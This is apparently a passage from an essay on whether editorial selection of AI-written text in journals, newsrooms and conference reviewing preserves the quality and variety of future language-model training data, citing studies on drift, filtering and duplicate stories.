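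*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) gives this view some theoretical support. Riis studied simple models that predict each word from the few words before it and publish text for later models to learn from. When the models publish everything they generate, the text loses any structure longer than their short memory. When publication rewards quality, correctness or novelty, some of that structure survives indefinitely. The proof covers only these simple models, but it suggests that editors' standards matter, not only the source of the text.

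An editor who prefers familiar writing could make AI training text lose variety faster. Le tested a filter that kept the half of a small model's output to which the model assigned the highest probability. After ten generations, the training text had 5% as many rare words as at the start, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. A publisher looking for another book like last year's bestseller selects in a similar way, though far less strictly.

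The cases in earlier sections give the optimistic view mixed support. Editors at Organization Science rejected most heavily AI-written papers before review, so the journal's published papers are probably better training data than its submissions. In the newspaper audit, by contrast, researchers found errors far more often in the AI-labeled articles they checked than in the others. Newsrooms that generate their own articles have no submissions to choose from, and some have nobody to check the result.

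Chatbots also help select papers. Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI-written peer reviews at a major conference gave scores a full point higher on average and put less weight on the clarity and significance of the research. ICML's experiment suggests this may not have changed which papers were accepted. But if AI reviewers favor the kind of writing that AI produces, acceptance by a conference would be a weaker sign that a paper belongs in a training collection.

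Editors judge one piece at a time. Suppose a hundred magazines each receive a well-made chatbot story about a lighthouse keeper and his dead wife, and each prints it because it is the best story that month. No editor has made a mistake, but a developer who collects all hundred magazines gets nearly the same story a hundred times. Developers can remove near-copies, but they would have to compare plots as well as sentences.

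Strict selection can also remove useful text. Riis notes that finished work helps a model learn to produce a finished proof or program, while failed attempts help it learn how to search for one. Journals mostly publish results that worked, but they also have drafts, reviewers' objections and authors' replies. These would be valuable additions to training data, though authors and reviewers would have to agree to their use.

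Developers could test the optimistic view by training three copies of a small model on the same human text. The first would also train on AI-drafted papers that a journal accepted, the second on AI-drafted papers it rejected, and the third on more human papers. If the first matched the third on both accuracy and rare vocabulary, developers would have good reason to trust that journal's editors. If it matched only on accuracy, they could still use the accepted papers but would need to get variety from somewhere else.
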